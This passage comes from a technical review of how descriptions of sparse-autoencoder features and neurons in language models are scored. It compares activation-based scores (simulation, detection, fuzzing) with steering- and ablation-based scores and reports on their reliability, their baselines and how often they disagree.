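
The language models probably didn't use these giveaways much, because they don't see the right answers and would have to work out for themselves whether a mark in the middle suggests an activating window or a non-activating one. For each of three scorers, Chen found 16 windows where the middle-token rule gives the wrong answer. The scorers accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 activating windows and rejected all 5 non-activating ones. This isn't settled, since 16 windows is very few and the scorers tended to do better on features where counting marks also works better.

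A scorer trained on such data is at more risk of letting wrong descriptions through. Chen trained a small model to predict activations in Neuronpedia's windows, which scored 0.526 on features it hadn't seen. An identical model trained without descriptions scored 0.438.

### Shuffling the descriptions

A simple way to check that a scorer is using the descriptions is to swap them between features and run the test again. If the score hardly changes, the scorer wasn't using them.

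Chen did this on a cleaner set of passages. For each of 49 features, the set has about five 64-token windows in which the feature is active, cut so that the active token can be anywhere, and about five random windows. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text. Its simulation score averaged 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The best rule based on position alone scored 0.015. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 0.194 with the real descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

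So at least some scorers use the descriptions, and the test is still possible without the position cue. Jev scored higher on Neuronpedia's original windows (0.478), but it ranked the features fairly similarly on both sets (Spearman correlation 0.73). Chen concluded that the giveaways make the level of a score hard to interpret but don't show that existing rankings are wrong.

Even with windows cut at random positions, a scorer gets some credit just for telling which windows are active, because half of Chen's windows are random text. That accounted for 0.045 of Jev's 0.331, and the rest came from finding the right tokens within windows. Recomputed activations also depend on the special marker that normally opens a text. Their median correlation with Neuronpedia's was 0.98 when Chen included the marker and 0.08 without it.

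The bigger limitation is that shuffling compares a description only with ones that are wrong about nearly everything. In the kettle example, "customer complaints" had a simulation score of 0.60. A description taken from an unrelated feature, such as "legal clauses", would presumably score close to zero, so "customer complaints" would easily pass this control. A harder version would swap descriptions only between similar features. If the refund feature scored just as well with the description of a neighbouring feature for complaints, its own description would not be specific enough.

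### How much scores change from one run to the next

A wrong description can also pass by luck. Van der Ben and colleagues scored the same features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure each time. They did this for SAEs on two models, the small Pythia-160M and the Swiss model Apertus-8B, and measured reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

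An ICC of 1 means that every feature keeps its score whatever the researchers change. Around 0, repeated scores of one feature differ as much as scores of different features do. (Estimates can come out slightly negative.) Van der Ben and colleagues call anything below 0.5 poor. These are their results for three of the scores, with Pythia first and Apertus second:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
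|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw of passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

The second row is the most worrying, because a random draw shouldn't matter. Each draw took ten passages from the hundred that activate the feature most. For one feature, the explainer wrote almost the same description all five times, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score was 0.65 every time. With a simulation cut-off of 0.7, the description would have passed on one draw and failed on another. Anyone who keeps only the top-scoring descriptions from a test this noisy will keep some that scored well by chance.

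Larger tests would probably give more consistent scores, since the detection test here used at most ten activating passages and ten others. The ICC for random draws also falls when all features' scores rise or fall together, as they did here. The average simulation score on Pythia was 0.52 for one draw and −0.12 for another. These shifts are only part of the explanation, because the features' rankings changed too. For simulation and detection, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance.

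Changes between text collections are sometimes legitimate, since a feature for programming syntax should look different on Wikipedia. But scores were also unreliable between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections of web text. Chen cites *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) for the earlier finding that explanations depend on the data used to find the top activations.

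Comparing SAEs by their scores is therefore risky. In van der Ben and colleagues' full breakdown of the variance in simulation scores, the random draw accounted for about half and the type of SAE for 2% to 3%.

Van der Ben and colleagues propose repeating the test on several draws and reporting how well the results agree. They suggest an ICC of at least 0.5 and an overlap between the top features at least twice what chance would give. Repeating the test can reveal a lucky score, but not a description that is wrong every time. They say explicitly that they tested reliability and not validity. "Customer complaints" and "grievances from customers" might get nearly identical scores on every draw, and both would still be wrong about the refund feature.

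### High scores on untrained models

Descriptions can score well even for features of models that have learned nothing. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They also included a control in which they replaced each token's starting representation with fresh random noise every time the token appeared. Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions for 100 features from each SAE and scored them, mainly by fuzzing.

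On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed close to 0.5, the level of guessing. The paper lists ten features for layers 0 to 16 in each version. In that tiny sample, the average score is 0.92 for the trained model, 0.83 for a random model that kept the original token representations, and 0.51 for the control. The gap between trained and random versions was wider on the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that scores separated trained from random one-layer models well.

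Heap and colleagues suggest that a random model can have features that are easy to describe because random weights preserve structure already in the text. Suppose the input to a layer is a sum of a few active directions, x = Dz, where D holds the directions and z gives their strengths. Multiplying by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has new directions but the same z. Only a few directions are still active, so an SAE can find them. Real layers are more complicated, but small experiments with random networks gave similar results.

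Many features in random models respond to a single word. One has a description about the word "record" that scores 0.97. The description is accurate about what activates the feature, but it would be a mistake to conclude from the high score that the model had learned something about records.

Other high-scoring descriptions are wrong. Heap and colleagues list one from a random model that refers to "physical body parts or objects held in the hand" and scores 0.92. The feature seems to respond to the word "hand", which is part of the phrase "on the other hand" in three of the five passages shown. Another description, which scores 0.93, says that the feature responds to the token "ol", but the passages contain words like "undaunted" and "haunted", and the active part seems to be "unted". The description also says that the token is often a suffix, which may explain the high score.

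Heap and colleagues recommend running the same procedure on a randomised model and reporting both results. They also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if features there respond to ideas rather than particular words. In random models it tended to stay low. Only the trained model had features with both a wide spread and a high score.

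A random baseline helps judge a whole set of scores, but it doesn't show which descriptions in the set are wrong. The spread of words a feature responds to doesn't show this either, because a trained model may well have a useful feature for a single word, and a feature that responds to many words can still have a description that is too broad.

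## How descriptions are scored by changing the feature

An output-causal score measures how well a feature's description matches the change in a model's output when researchers change the feature. The score depends on how and how much they change the feature, and on how they compare the description with the result.

### Ways of changing a feature

Suppose x is the model's internal activity on a token, fᵢ(x) is the feature's activation and dᵢ is its direction. The usual interventions all replace x with

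x′ = x + (v − fᵢ(x))dᵢ

and let the model carry on from there. They differ only in v, the feature's new activation.

Additive steering raises the activation by a fixed amount α, so the formula reduces to x′ = x + αdᵢ. Clamping sets v to the same value on every token, usually a high one. Zero ablation sets v to 0, and mean ablation sets it to the feature's average activation over some collection of text. For example, the invented refund feature has an activation of 8 on "refund" and 0 on "kettle". If its average is 0.1, the interventions give these new activations:

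| Intervention | On "refund" | On "kettle" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 |
| Additive steering by 10 | 18 | 10 |
| Clamping to 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ablation | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Zero ablation does nothing on "kettle", because the feature was already inactive there. Steering works on any text.

An SAE's sum of features only approximates x. If researchers edit the sum and use it in place of x, the approximation error also changes the output, as it would even if they edited no features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* that inserting one SAE into the small model Pythia 160M made it predict text about as badly as a version trained on only 10% of the data.

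The solution is to keep the error. For zero ablation, Paulo and colleagues compute the SAE's sum x̂ and record the error e = x − x̂. They then set the feature to zero, recompute the sum as x̂′, and add the error back:

x′ = x̂′ + e = x − fᵢ(x)dᵢ

Everything except the feature's own contribution cancels out.

Setting a neuron to zero is a questionable way to remove its effect. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a model's components. If a neuron usually sits near 3, setting it to zero is a large and unusual change. Mean ablation, which sets the neuron to its average over a chosen set of texts, avoids this. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), it removes only the information that varies across those texts. The choice between zero and the mean probably matters less for SAE features,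 which are zero on most tokens.

An interchange intervention copies v from another input. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* illustrates this with the prompts "The year after 2000 is" and "The year after 2023 is". The method records a neuron's activation on the first prompt, then runs the model on the second prompt with that value in place of the neuron's own. If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001 instead of 2024. The score is the share of prompt pairs for which the model, with the value replaced, gives the first prompt's answer.

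The copied value is one that the feature takes on ordinary text, which is an advantage over clamping the feature to a high value. But the method needs a task whose answer depends on the concept, and the model has to get every case right before the intervention. These conditions are easy to meet for years and capital cities but much harder for "legal clauses". The researchers also wrote two tasks for each concept, because two neurons described as "numerical values" may have different functions, such as detecting a number and comparing two numbers.

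### Matching the strength of interventions

A strong enough intervention on a feature can make the model write the same few words whatever the prompt. Those words are easy to describe, so a feature can seem easier to describe just because the intervention was stronger. Adding the same amount to every feature doesn't solve this, because an increase of 10 might barely affect the output for one feature and overwhelm it for another.

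Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions that change the output by the same amount. They measure the change by the KL divergence between the original next-token probabilities p and the new ones p′, averaged over the prompts:

KL = Σ p(token) × log[p(token) / p′(token)]

Suppose the model gives "sorry" a 10% chance of coming next, and steering raises that to 42% while shrinking all other tokens in proportion. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence is 0.1 × log(0.1/0.42) + 0.9 × log(0.9/0.58), or about 0.25. Raising "sorry" to 58% would give about 0.51, and raising it to 90% about 1.76. To reach a target KL divergence, Paulo and colleagues try different values of α for each feature, narrowing the range until the divergence is within 10% of the target.

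In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show that the results of comparing two edits can depend on which measure of strength is matched. They copied the activations of a fixed group of SAE features from one sentence to another, keeping the approximation error, and checked whether Llama 3.1 8B switched between "is" and "are". They did this with the SAE's usual activations and with activations recomputed by another method. When they matched the length of the added vectors, the recomputed version failed to produce 11 of the 175 switches that the usual version produced, and produced one that the usual version did not. When they matched KL divergence instead, the two versions agreed on all 304 inputs.

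KL divergence may not always be the best measure to match. In a small test with "himself" and "herself", Zhang and colleagues got closer agreement by matching the length of the edit separately on each token. The KL divergence they matched also includes the answer words, so the matching itself probably produced some of the agreement in the first experiment.

### The intervention score

Paulo and colleagues' intervention score measures how much more likely a language model finds the description after reading steered text than after reading normal text:

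S = Eₓ[Eᵢ log p(z | i) − E_g log p(z | g)]

Here z is the description, x is a prompt, i is text the model generates from x under steering, g is text it generates from x without steering, and E is an average. The scorer's surprisal is −log p, so S is the average drop in the scorer's surprisal for the description. This reverses surprisal scoring, which measures surprisal for the text given the description.

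Scoring a feature starts with 40 passages of 64 tokens in which it is active, eight from each fifth of its activation range. The explainer gets 10 of them, and the other 30 are used for scoring. Each passage is cut off after the first token that activates the feature. The model then continues the shortened passage twice, writing up to 8 tokens each time. For one continuation, the feature's activation is increased from the last token of the shortened passage onwards.

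The scorer is Llama 3.1 8B without chat training. Paulo and colleagues chose this version because its probabilities are better calibrated. The scorer receives the passage, followed by an unfinished sentence saying that the passage contains "an amplified amount of", and the test records the probability it assigns to the description as the ending. The prompt begins with a few worked examples, such as a passage about the Great Wall of China with the answer "Asia".

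For the refund feature, a scoring prompt might end with "Please refund". Normally the model continues with "the full price to my card", and with the feature raised it continues with "me, and I'm so sorry to ask". These are invented average log-probabilities for the descriptions:

| Description | After normal text | After steered text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "apologies" | −8.5 | −6.0 | +2.5 |
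| "customer complaints" | −9.0 | −8.2 | +0.8 |
| "mentions of refunds" | −7.4 | −7.3 | +0.1 |

A score of +2.5 means steering makes the description "apologies" about 12 times as likely, since e²·⁵ ≈ 12. "Mentions of refunds" becomes only about 11% more likely. That description is the most likely one after normal text, because the scorer's worked examples seem to include the prompt, and this prompt already contains "refund". Subtracting the two log-probabilities removes that advantage, along with most of the advantage that a short or common phrase would have over a long or rare one.

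The score has no fixed maximum, so it has to be compared with baselines. For one baseline, Paulo and colleagues swapped descriptions between features at the same layer and strength. For another, they scored an SAE made of 131,072 random directions, of which 50 could be active at a time. This second baseline tests whether pushing a model in a random direction produces an effect that a description can capture.

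In a late layer of Gemma 2 9B, the real descriptions scored higher than the shuffled ones, and the trained SAE's features scored higher than random directions, especially under stronger interventions. Scores were higher in later layers, probably because these layers are closer to the output. But random directions had no describable effect even in late layers, so being close to the output wasn't enough by itself.

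### Choosing between steered texts

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use a multiple-choice test. They steer the described feature and two random features, which gives three sets of texts. They then give the description and all three sets to a judge, GPT-4o mini, and ask it to pick the set that matches the description. The description passes if the judge picks the set from the described feature. A random guess would be right a third of the time.

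Each set contains 12 texts of up to 25 tokens, which the model generates by continuing three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", at four clamping values. Two values raise the feature's activation and two lower it, in each direction to KL divergences of 0.25 and 0.5. With KL targets of 0.5 and 1, the results on 800 features were similar, but more of the text was degenerate.

If the random features concern French cooking and dates, a judge should easily match the description "apologies" to the refund feature's texts. The description "mentions of refunds" would help the judge little, so it would pass about a third of the time, or somewhat more if the apologies mention orders and payments. This test is less clear-cut because half the texts come from pushing the feature down, and for the refund feature those six texts would presumably contain fewer apologies than usual.

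Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the test is fairly noisy. They reduced the noise by testing thousands of features, which makes an average more reliable but not the result for any one description. They also had three graduate students judge 100 features, and a statistical test supported using the language model in place of a human judge. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a model to write descriptions, still uses the same three-way choice with strengths matched by KL divergence.

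A simpler alternative is to have the judge compare steered text with unsteered text. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), GPT-5.1 rated how steering changed the text's relation to the described concept on a scale from 1 to 5, with 3 meaning no difference. A rating of 4 or more counted as a success. The paper used α = 5 for every feature, so a low rating might mean that the description was wrong or that the steering was too weak.

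### How explainers write output-side descriptions

To describe a feature's effects, an explainer needs evidence about the output. Two common methods provide this evidence, and both produce a list of tokens.

Vocabulary projection starts from the way a language model produces its predictions. At the end of its last layer, the model multiplies its internal activity by a matrix W, which turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and the model converts them into probabilities. Vocabulary projection applies the same step directly to a feature's direction:

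w = W × LayerNorm(dᵢ)

LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step. The largest entries of w belong to tokens the feature should promote, and the smallest to tokens it should suppress. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the explainer the top and bottom 50 tokens. For the refund feature, the top tokens might be "sorry", "apologise" and "regret".

This method doesn't run the model with the feature changed, and it skips every layer between the feature and the output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore call it correlative, even though its descriptions are about outputs. Liu and colleagues call it a geometric proxy. They found that in early layers the projected tokens often resemble the ones that activate the feature, so the list of projected tokens may just repeat what the activations already show. In late layers, the list is closer to the effect of steering because fewer layers are skipped.

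Token change does involve an intervention. Gur-Arieh and colleagues run the model on 32 random passages of 32 tokens, first normally and then with the feature clamped to a high value. They average the change in each token's logit over all positions and give the explainer the 20 tokens that rose most and the 20 that fell most. Paulo and colleagues use a variant in which the explainer is also shown the prompts. In one example, the intervention raised the probability of "one" by 0.1 after "insurance does not cover claims for accounts with". From this and similar changes after other prompts, the explainer produces the description "numbers".

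Both methods take little computation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimated that describing all the neurons in Gemma 2 2B from activating text takes 100 to 1,000 times as much, even with a fairly small collection of text. But a list of tokens can only reveal effects that show up as particular words, so a feature that makes sentences longer, or that keeps track of position in a text, might produce a list with no obvious theme.

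### Scores based on token changes

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* introduced an output score that needs neither a judge nor a written description. It uses the feature's top 20 tokens from vocabulary projection as a stand-in for a description, and tests whether steering really promotes them. The model receives a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and the researchers look up the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens in its next-token predictions. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary contains |V| tokens, then:

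P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

output score = P(with steering) − P(without steering)

Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, and steering moves "sorry" from rank 400 with probability 0.0001 to rank 1 with probability 0.3. P rises from about 0.0001 to about 0.3, so the score is about 0.3. Rank hardly matters here, because any token with a substantial probability ranks near the top. In practice, the score is roughly the probability steering gives to the best of the 20 tokens.

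One feature that promotes "hair" scored 0.81, and steering with it at a suitable strength produced a sensible sentence about a girl with messy hair. The "primary" feature, which only made the model repeat "school", scored 0.000005.

This score is fast because it needs only one run of the model per feature. But it always adds ten times the activation of the strongest feature on the prompt, without adjusting that amount to make the size of the effect comparable across features. It can also miss a feature that has a clear effect through later layers, if the tokens the feature promotes there differ from those that vocabulary projection lists.

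Evidence on the score's practical value is mixed. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov discarded features with output scores below 0.1, which raised the average result on AxBench, a steering benchmark, from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Liu and colleagues found no such gain on the smaller Gemma 2 2B, though they also used a different judge and different steering strengths. In *Steering LLMs?* (2026), removing an output score from the procedure for choosing features made little difference.

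Liu and colleagues built a score that does test a written description. They steer the feature in text that already activates it, since they want to know what it does there, and record up to 30 tokens whose logits rose most and 30 whose logits fell most. A judge then marks the tokens that fit the description:

score = (rises on fitting tokens − falls on fitting tokens) / total rises

The second term lowers the scores of broad descriptions, which tend to fit suppressed tokens as well as promoted ones. Suppose that raising the refund feature changes the logits of "sorry" by +3, "apologise" by +2, "unfortunately" by +1 and "thanks" by −3. The description "apologies" fits the first two, so it scores 5/6, or 0.83. "Politeness" also fits "thanks", which lowers its score to (5 − 3)/6, or 0.33. "Mentions of refunds" fits none of the tokens and scores zero. With the pass mark of 0.5 that Liu and colleagues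 use, only "apologies" passes.

The score still depends on what the judge counts as a fit. When Liu and colleagues repeated the judging with a second language model, it agreed with the first on 87.1% of pass decisions.

### Replacing activations with the description's predictions

OpenAI's ablation scoring is a hybrid of the two families, because it puts the simulator's predictions into the running model and measures the change in the output. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula, which can be written as:

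score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(mean)

D(simulated) is the average difference between the model's original output and its output with simulated activations, which researchers first have to convert to the neuron's scale. D(mean) is the average difference when the neuron is fixed at its mean activation. Both use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL divergence that compares two distributions with their midpoint. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one that is no better than using the mean scores 0. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) adapts the method to image classifiers by comparing losses instead of output distributions.

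This method still tests an input-side description, but it weights each wrong prediction by its effect on the output. Suppose fixing the refund feature at its average changes the output by 0.020 on the kettle message. If replacing the feature's activations with those predicted from "mentions of refunds" changes the output by 0.002, that description scores 0.90. "Customer complaints" also predicts activity on "broken" and "kettle". If these extra predictions raise the change to 0.012, that description scores 0.40.

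Suppose the feature has no effect on the model's predictions around "broken" and "kettle". The false alarms there would not lower the score, and "customer complaints" would also score 0.90, though its simulation score would still be 0.60. "Apologies" would do badly in both cases. Its predictions could easily change the output by more than 0.020, which would make its score negative.

Paulo and Belrose extended this idea to a whole layer. They trained a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts the output of one part of a layer from its input. Theirs had 32,768 features, with 32 active on each token. Llama 3 8B predicted every feature's activation from its description, and they put the predictions back into Pythia 160M. Even after they rescaled the predictions to match how often each feature is active, Pythia predicted text about as badly as it did with that part of the layer set to zero.

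The main cause was false alarms. On average, the simulator using these descriptions correctly rejected only about 80% of the cases where a feature was inactive. With 32,768 features, that means over 6,000 false alarms on each token, compared with 32 features that should be active. Rescaling removed many of the false alarms but also many correct predictions. The result shows how accurate descriptions would have to be before they could replace the features they describe. It doesn't show that detection scores are useless, since descriptions with higher scores led to fewer false alarms and fewer misses.

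### What steering and ablation show

Steering shows what a feature can make the model do, while ablation shows what the feature was contributing on a particular text, and the two results can differ a lot. Suppose the model apologises in 60% of its replies to refund requests. Raising the refund feature might increase that to 95%, while setting it to zero might only reduce it to 57%. The description "apologies" would fit the steering result, but the ablation result suggests that other features produce most of the apologies in ordinary replies.

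A small effect from ablation doesn't prove the feature is unimportant, because other parts of the model may do the same work. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used ablation to test descriptions of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. If a description is right, removing the head should lower the probability of its associated token only on prompts where the description predicts activity. The probability fell more on those prompts, but not by much, perhaps because similar heads were also active or because backup heads took over. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls this kind of compensation self-repair.

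A steering test can also miss a real effect, for instance when it steers in the wrong direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes this error in a toy model whose true features the researchers knew. One SAE feature pointed opposite to its true counterpart, so raising it pushed the output below zero, and the model replaces negative outputs with zero. The measured effect was exactly 0.0 until the researchers corrected the sign.

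The choice between steering and ablation should depend on how the description will be used. If someone plans to steer with the feature, a steering test at a similar strength is the closest match. If they want to know why the model apologised in a particular email, they need to ablate the feature on that email, preferably along with related features.

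## How often the two kinds of score disagree

Few studies have run both kinds of test on the same features, and they compare different things. One scored each description both ways. Others wrote a separate description for each test, or chose features by their activations and then checked how changing those features affected the model's outputs. All of them found a lot of disagreement, but the amount varied with the kind of feature and its depth in the model.

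### The same descriptions on both tests

The most direct evidence comes from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who wrote several descriptions of each feature and tested each description on both inputs and outputs. The input test used generated sentences, and the output test used a choice between three sets of steered texts. The study covered 4,160 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B, 2,560 from Llama 3.1 8B, and 2,880 from GPT-2 small, plus 2,560 neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with equal numbers from every layer.

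Some SAE features came from the residual stream, the running total of the model's activity that every layer reads and adds to. Others came from the output of the MLP layers, which are among the components that add to this total. The neurons are inside the MLP layers.

The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed the input test, followed by the percentage that passed the output test. The 95% margins of error are between 1.2 and 2.8 points.

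| Explainer's evidence | Gemma 2, residual stream | Gemma 2, MLP | Llama 3.1, residual stream | Llama 3.1 Instruct, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating text | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| Activating text, best of several by simulation | – | – | – | 89.8 / 39.0 |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| Token change | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
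| Activating text and projection | 66.9 / 52.0 | 56.6 / 38.6 | 36.9 / 68.9 | 86.7 / 40.7 |
| Activating text and token change | 67.0 / 61.9 | 56.4 / 46.2 | 37.2 / 68.0 | 87.2 / 41.7 |
| Projection and token change | 53.1 / 63.0 | 24.3 / 46.6 | 20.9 / 67.4 | 72.4 / 44.3 |
| All three | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
| All three, as separate descriptions joined together | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

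Descriptions written from activating text scored higher on inputs than those written from either kind of token list, in every column and by up to 29.5 points. The descriptions from token lists usually scored higher on outputs, but by 8.9 points at most. Gur-Arieh and colleagues present this as a pattern across all models and feature types, but their Llama SAE features are an exception. For those features, descriptions from activating text did as well on outputs as those from token change, and better than those from vocabulary projection.

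The averages also set a minimum for how often the two tests disagreed. If a share p of descriptions passes the input test and a share q passes the output test, then:

share that passes one test and fails the other ≥ |p − q|

For neurons described from activating text, at least 48.7% of descriptions passed one test and failed the other, with more passing the input test than the output test. For Llama's SAE features, the minimum is 41.5%, and more descriptions passed the output test. For Gemma's residual stream, the minimum is 7.4%, though the real figure could be much higher. If the two results were independent, about 50% of the Gemma descriptions would have passed exactly one test.

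Some of this disagreement comes from the tests' pass marks and not from the descriptions. A judge who guesses on the output test is right a third of the time. If the judge recognises the right texts for some descriptions and guesses for the rest, then:

share recognised = (pass rate − 1/3) / (2/3)

By this formula, the judge recognised the right texts for about 58% of the descriptions written from activating text for Llama SAE features, 24% for Gemma's residual stream, 5% for neurons and 3% for Gemma's MLP layers. The last figure is within the margin of error of zero, so the descriptions of MLP features gave the judge no detectable help.

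The input test favors neurons over SAE features. An SAE feature that stays at zero on all ten sentences produces a tie, which counts as a fail. A neuron nearly always has some activation, so even a wrong description of a neuron would presumably pass about half the time. The 85.6% for neurons is therefore weaker evidence of accurate descriptions than it appears, and it doesn't show that neurons are easier to describe than SAE features.

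The second row of the table shows the effect of choosing between descriptions by simulation, a correlational score, as Transluce did. Compared with ordinary descriptions from activating text, Transluce's had pass rates 4.2 points higher on the input test and 2.1 points higher on the output test, though the second gain could be noise. So selecting by simulation didn't make the descriptions worse on outputs, but it did little to improve them. Transluce's procedure was also more complex overall, so the selection step may not account for all of either change.

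For Gemma's residual stream, an explainer given all three kinds of evidence scored 10 points higher than the best single method on the input test and 8 points higher on the output test. This suggests that the two tests mostly reward different information, which one description can combine. For neurons, however, every combination scored lower on the output test than vocabulary projection alone.

### Features that are easier to describe from one side

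Some features may have an obvious effect on outputs but no obvious pattern in the text that activates them, or the reverse. Paulo and colleagues looked for this in SAE features from Gemma 2 9B by comparing fuzzing scores with intervention scores. At layer 32, features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average.

Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature that makes Gemma write words to do with reputation. It is active where the next word is likely to be one of these, but they found no simple description of the text that activates it. Its detection score was 0.6. Random descriptions typically get about 0.5, and three quarters of the features in their main comparison scored at least 0.63. An explainer would have to anticipate what Gemma is about to predict to describe the feature's inputs well, which may be hard if Gemma is doing something difficult.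 Describing its effect is easier, because the explainer only has to notice that the promoted words share a theme.

The negative relationship at layer 32 is between scores for two different descriptions of each feature. For fuzzing, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description from 40 activating passages. For the intervention score, Llama 3.1 8B wrote another from the changes in next-token probabilities when the researchers raised the feature. Features whose inputs are hard to describe therefore tend to have effects that are slightly easier to describe, but this doesn't mean that a description with a high fuzzing score will describe the output badly. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* cites the experiment as showing that descriptions written from activations correlate negatively with a feature's causal role, but the experiment didn't test that.

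The relationship was weak or absent at some other layers. In early layers, nearly all the intervention scores were small, so there was little variation for fuzzing scores to correlate with. There was also little correlation at layer 41, the last layer, and Paulo and colleagues had no clear explanation for this.

Noise could hide a stronger relationship. When two measurements both contain random error, the correlation between them shrinks roughly as follows:

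observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of first score × reliability of second score)

If both scores had a reliability of 0.4, a true correlation of −0.5 would be measured as −0.2. Van der Ben and colleagues found that fuzzing scores were at least this unreliable when the passages were redrawn at random, although their tests were smaller. Intervention scores are probably noisy too, because they come from short continuations of only 30 prompts. A correlation near zero in this experiment is therefore weak evidence that the two scores are unrelated.

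Reading the descriptions avoids some of these problems. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared pairs of descriptions by hand and found that 41% were similar, 13% had no clear relation, and the rest were in between. One of the features that needed both descriptions responds to political events and promotes words for days, weeks and months.

The percentages make the categories look clearer than they are. One feature classed as having a more general output description has the input description "information related to bird species and wildlife activities" and an output description about birdwatching and ornithology. Many readers would call these similar. In one pair classed as unrelated, one description is "mentions of notable locations, organizations, or events" and the other is about self-reflection, purpose and generalisation. Both are vague enough to fit a great deal of text. All the descriptions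 in this comparison had passed the tests, but for a pair like this, passing is weak evidence that either description is right. Some of the 13% may be features that nobody has described well.

Some features can at first be tested only by their effects on outputs. In some Gemma 2 SAEs, up to 29% of features were inactive on all the text that researchers had run through the model, so there were no activations to describe or predict. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 of these "dead" features and built prompts for each one from its output descriptions and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. Among these, 62% of the residual-stream features and 9.1% of the MLP-layer features activated on at least one of their prompts. Most of those that activated needed only a single token at the start of a text, which is hardly a realistic input. Still, the result shows that a feature's effects can offer clues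 to what activates it.

### Choosing features by their activations

People often want to use a feature, for example to steer the model or edit what it knows, so it matters whether features that look right from their activations also have the right effect.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* examined this question in 2023 for OpenAI's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons. The researchers picked six common concepts, which covered about 80,000 of the descriptions, or 27%: numbers, verbs, locations, names of people, time expressions and plurals. One of the two location tasks is to complete "The capital of Canada is". A number task is to convert miles to kilometres, and a verb task is to continue "They play piano every day, so I believe yesterday they also" with "played".

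They then made 256 random pairs of prompts for each task. For each pair, they copied the activations of a whole group of neurons from the first prompt into the second, and measured interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs for which this made the model give the first prompt's answer.

The researchers ranked the neurons in three ways and selected from 1% to 100% of them using each ranking. The first ranking was by how confidently OpenAI's descriptions linked each neuron to the concept, and the second was random. The third, token-activation correlation, favoured neurons with high activations on the concept's tokens in the test prompts and low activations on the other tokens.

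On most tasks, editing neurons chosen by their descriptions changed the answers about as often as editing random neurons. The one exception was numbers, where choosing by description worked better than choosing at random but much worse than choosing by token-activation correlation.

This result counts against OpenAI's descriptions much more than against correlation as such, although it is sometimes taken as evidence that activations are a poor guide to effects. The best ranking also used only activations. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest token-activation correlation accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping all the neurons in that layer, so the activations did contain useful information about which neurons mattered.

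The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the descriptions. The researchers measured token-activation correlation on the test prompts, but the explainer was not given those prompts. Swapping the first-layer neurons that respond to "Canada" is also close to swapping the word itself, so a large effect there isn't surprising. At most about 2% of the 80,000 descriptions can have scored 0.8 or more on simulation, so most were poor to begin with. No single neuron changed the model's answers on any task, which suggests that a description of one neuron would do poorly on this test however accurate it was.

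A newer experiment used SAE features and much better ways of searching. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten AI agents 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text, cats, tax filing and clinical symptoms. For each concept, each agent had to find the best match among the 131,072 features of an SAE for layer 9 or 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The agents could write their own texts and see which features were active on them, but they could not steer, so they had to choose by activations alone.

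The benchmark then scored each chosen feature on texts that the agents hadn't seen. These included texts with the concept, unrelated texts, and near misses such as an English passage about Portuguese. The activation score rescales AUROC so that guessing gets 0 and perfect separation gets 100:

activation score = 100 × max(0, 2 × AUROC − 1)

For steering, GPT-4o rated from 0 to 4 how strongly the concept appeared in the model's replies. T is the average rating, and the random control is an equally large push in a random direction:

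steering score = 100 × max(0, [T(steered) − max(T(unsteered), T(random))] / 4)

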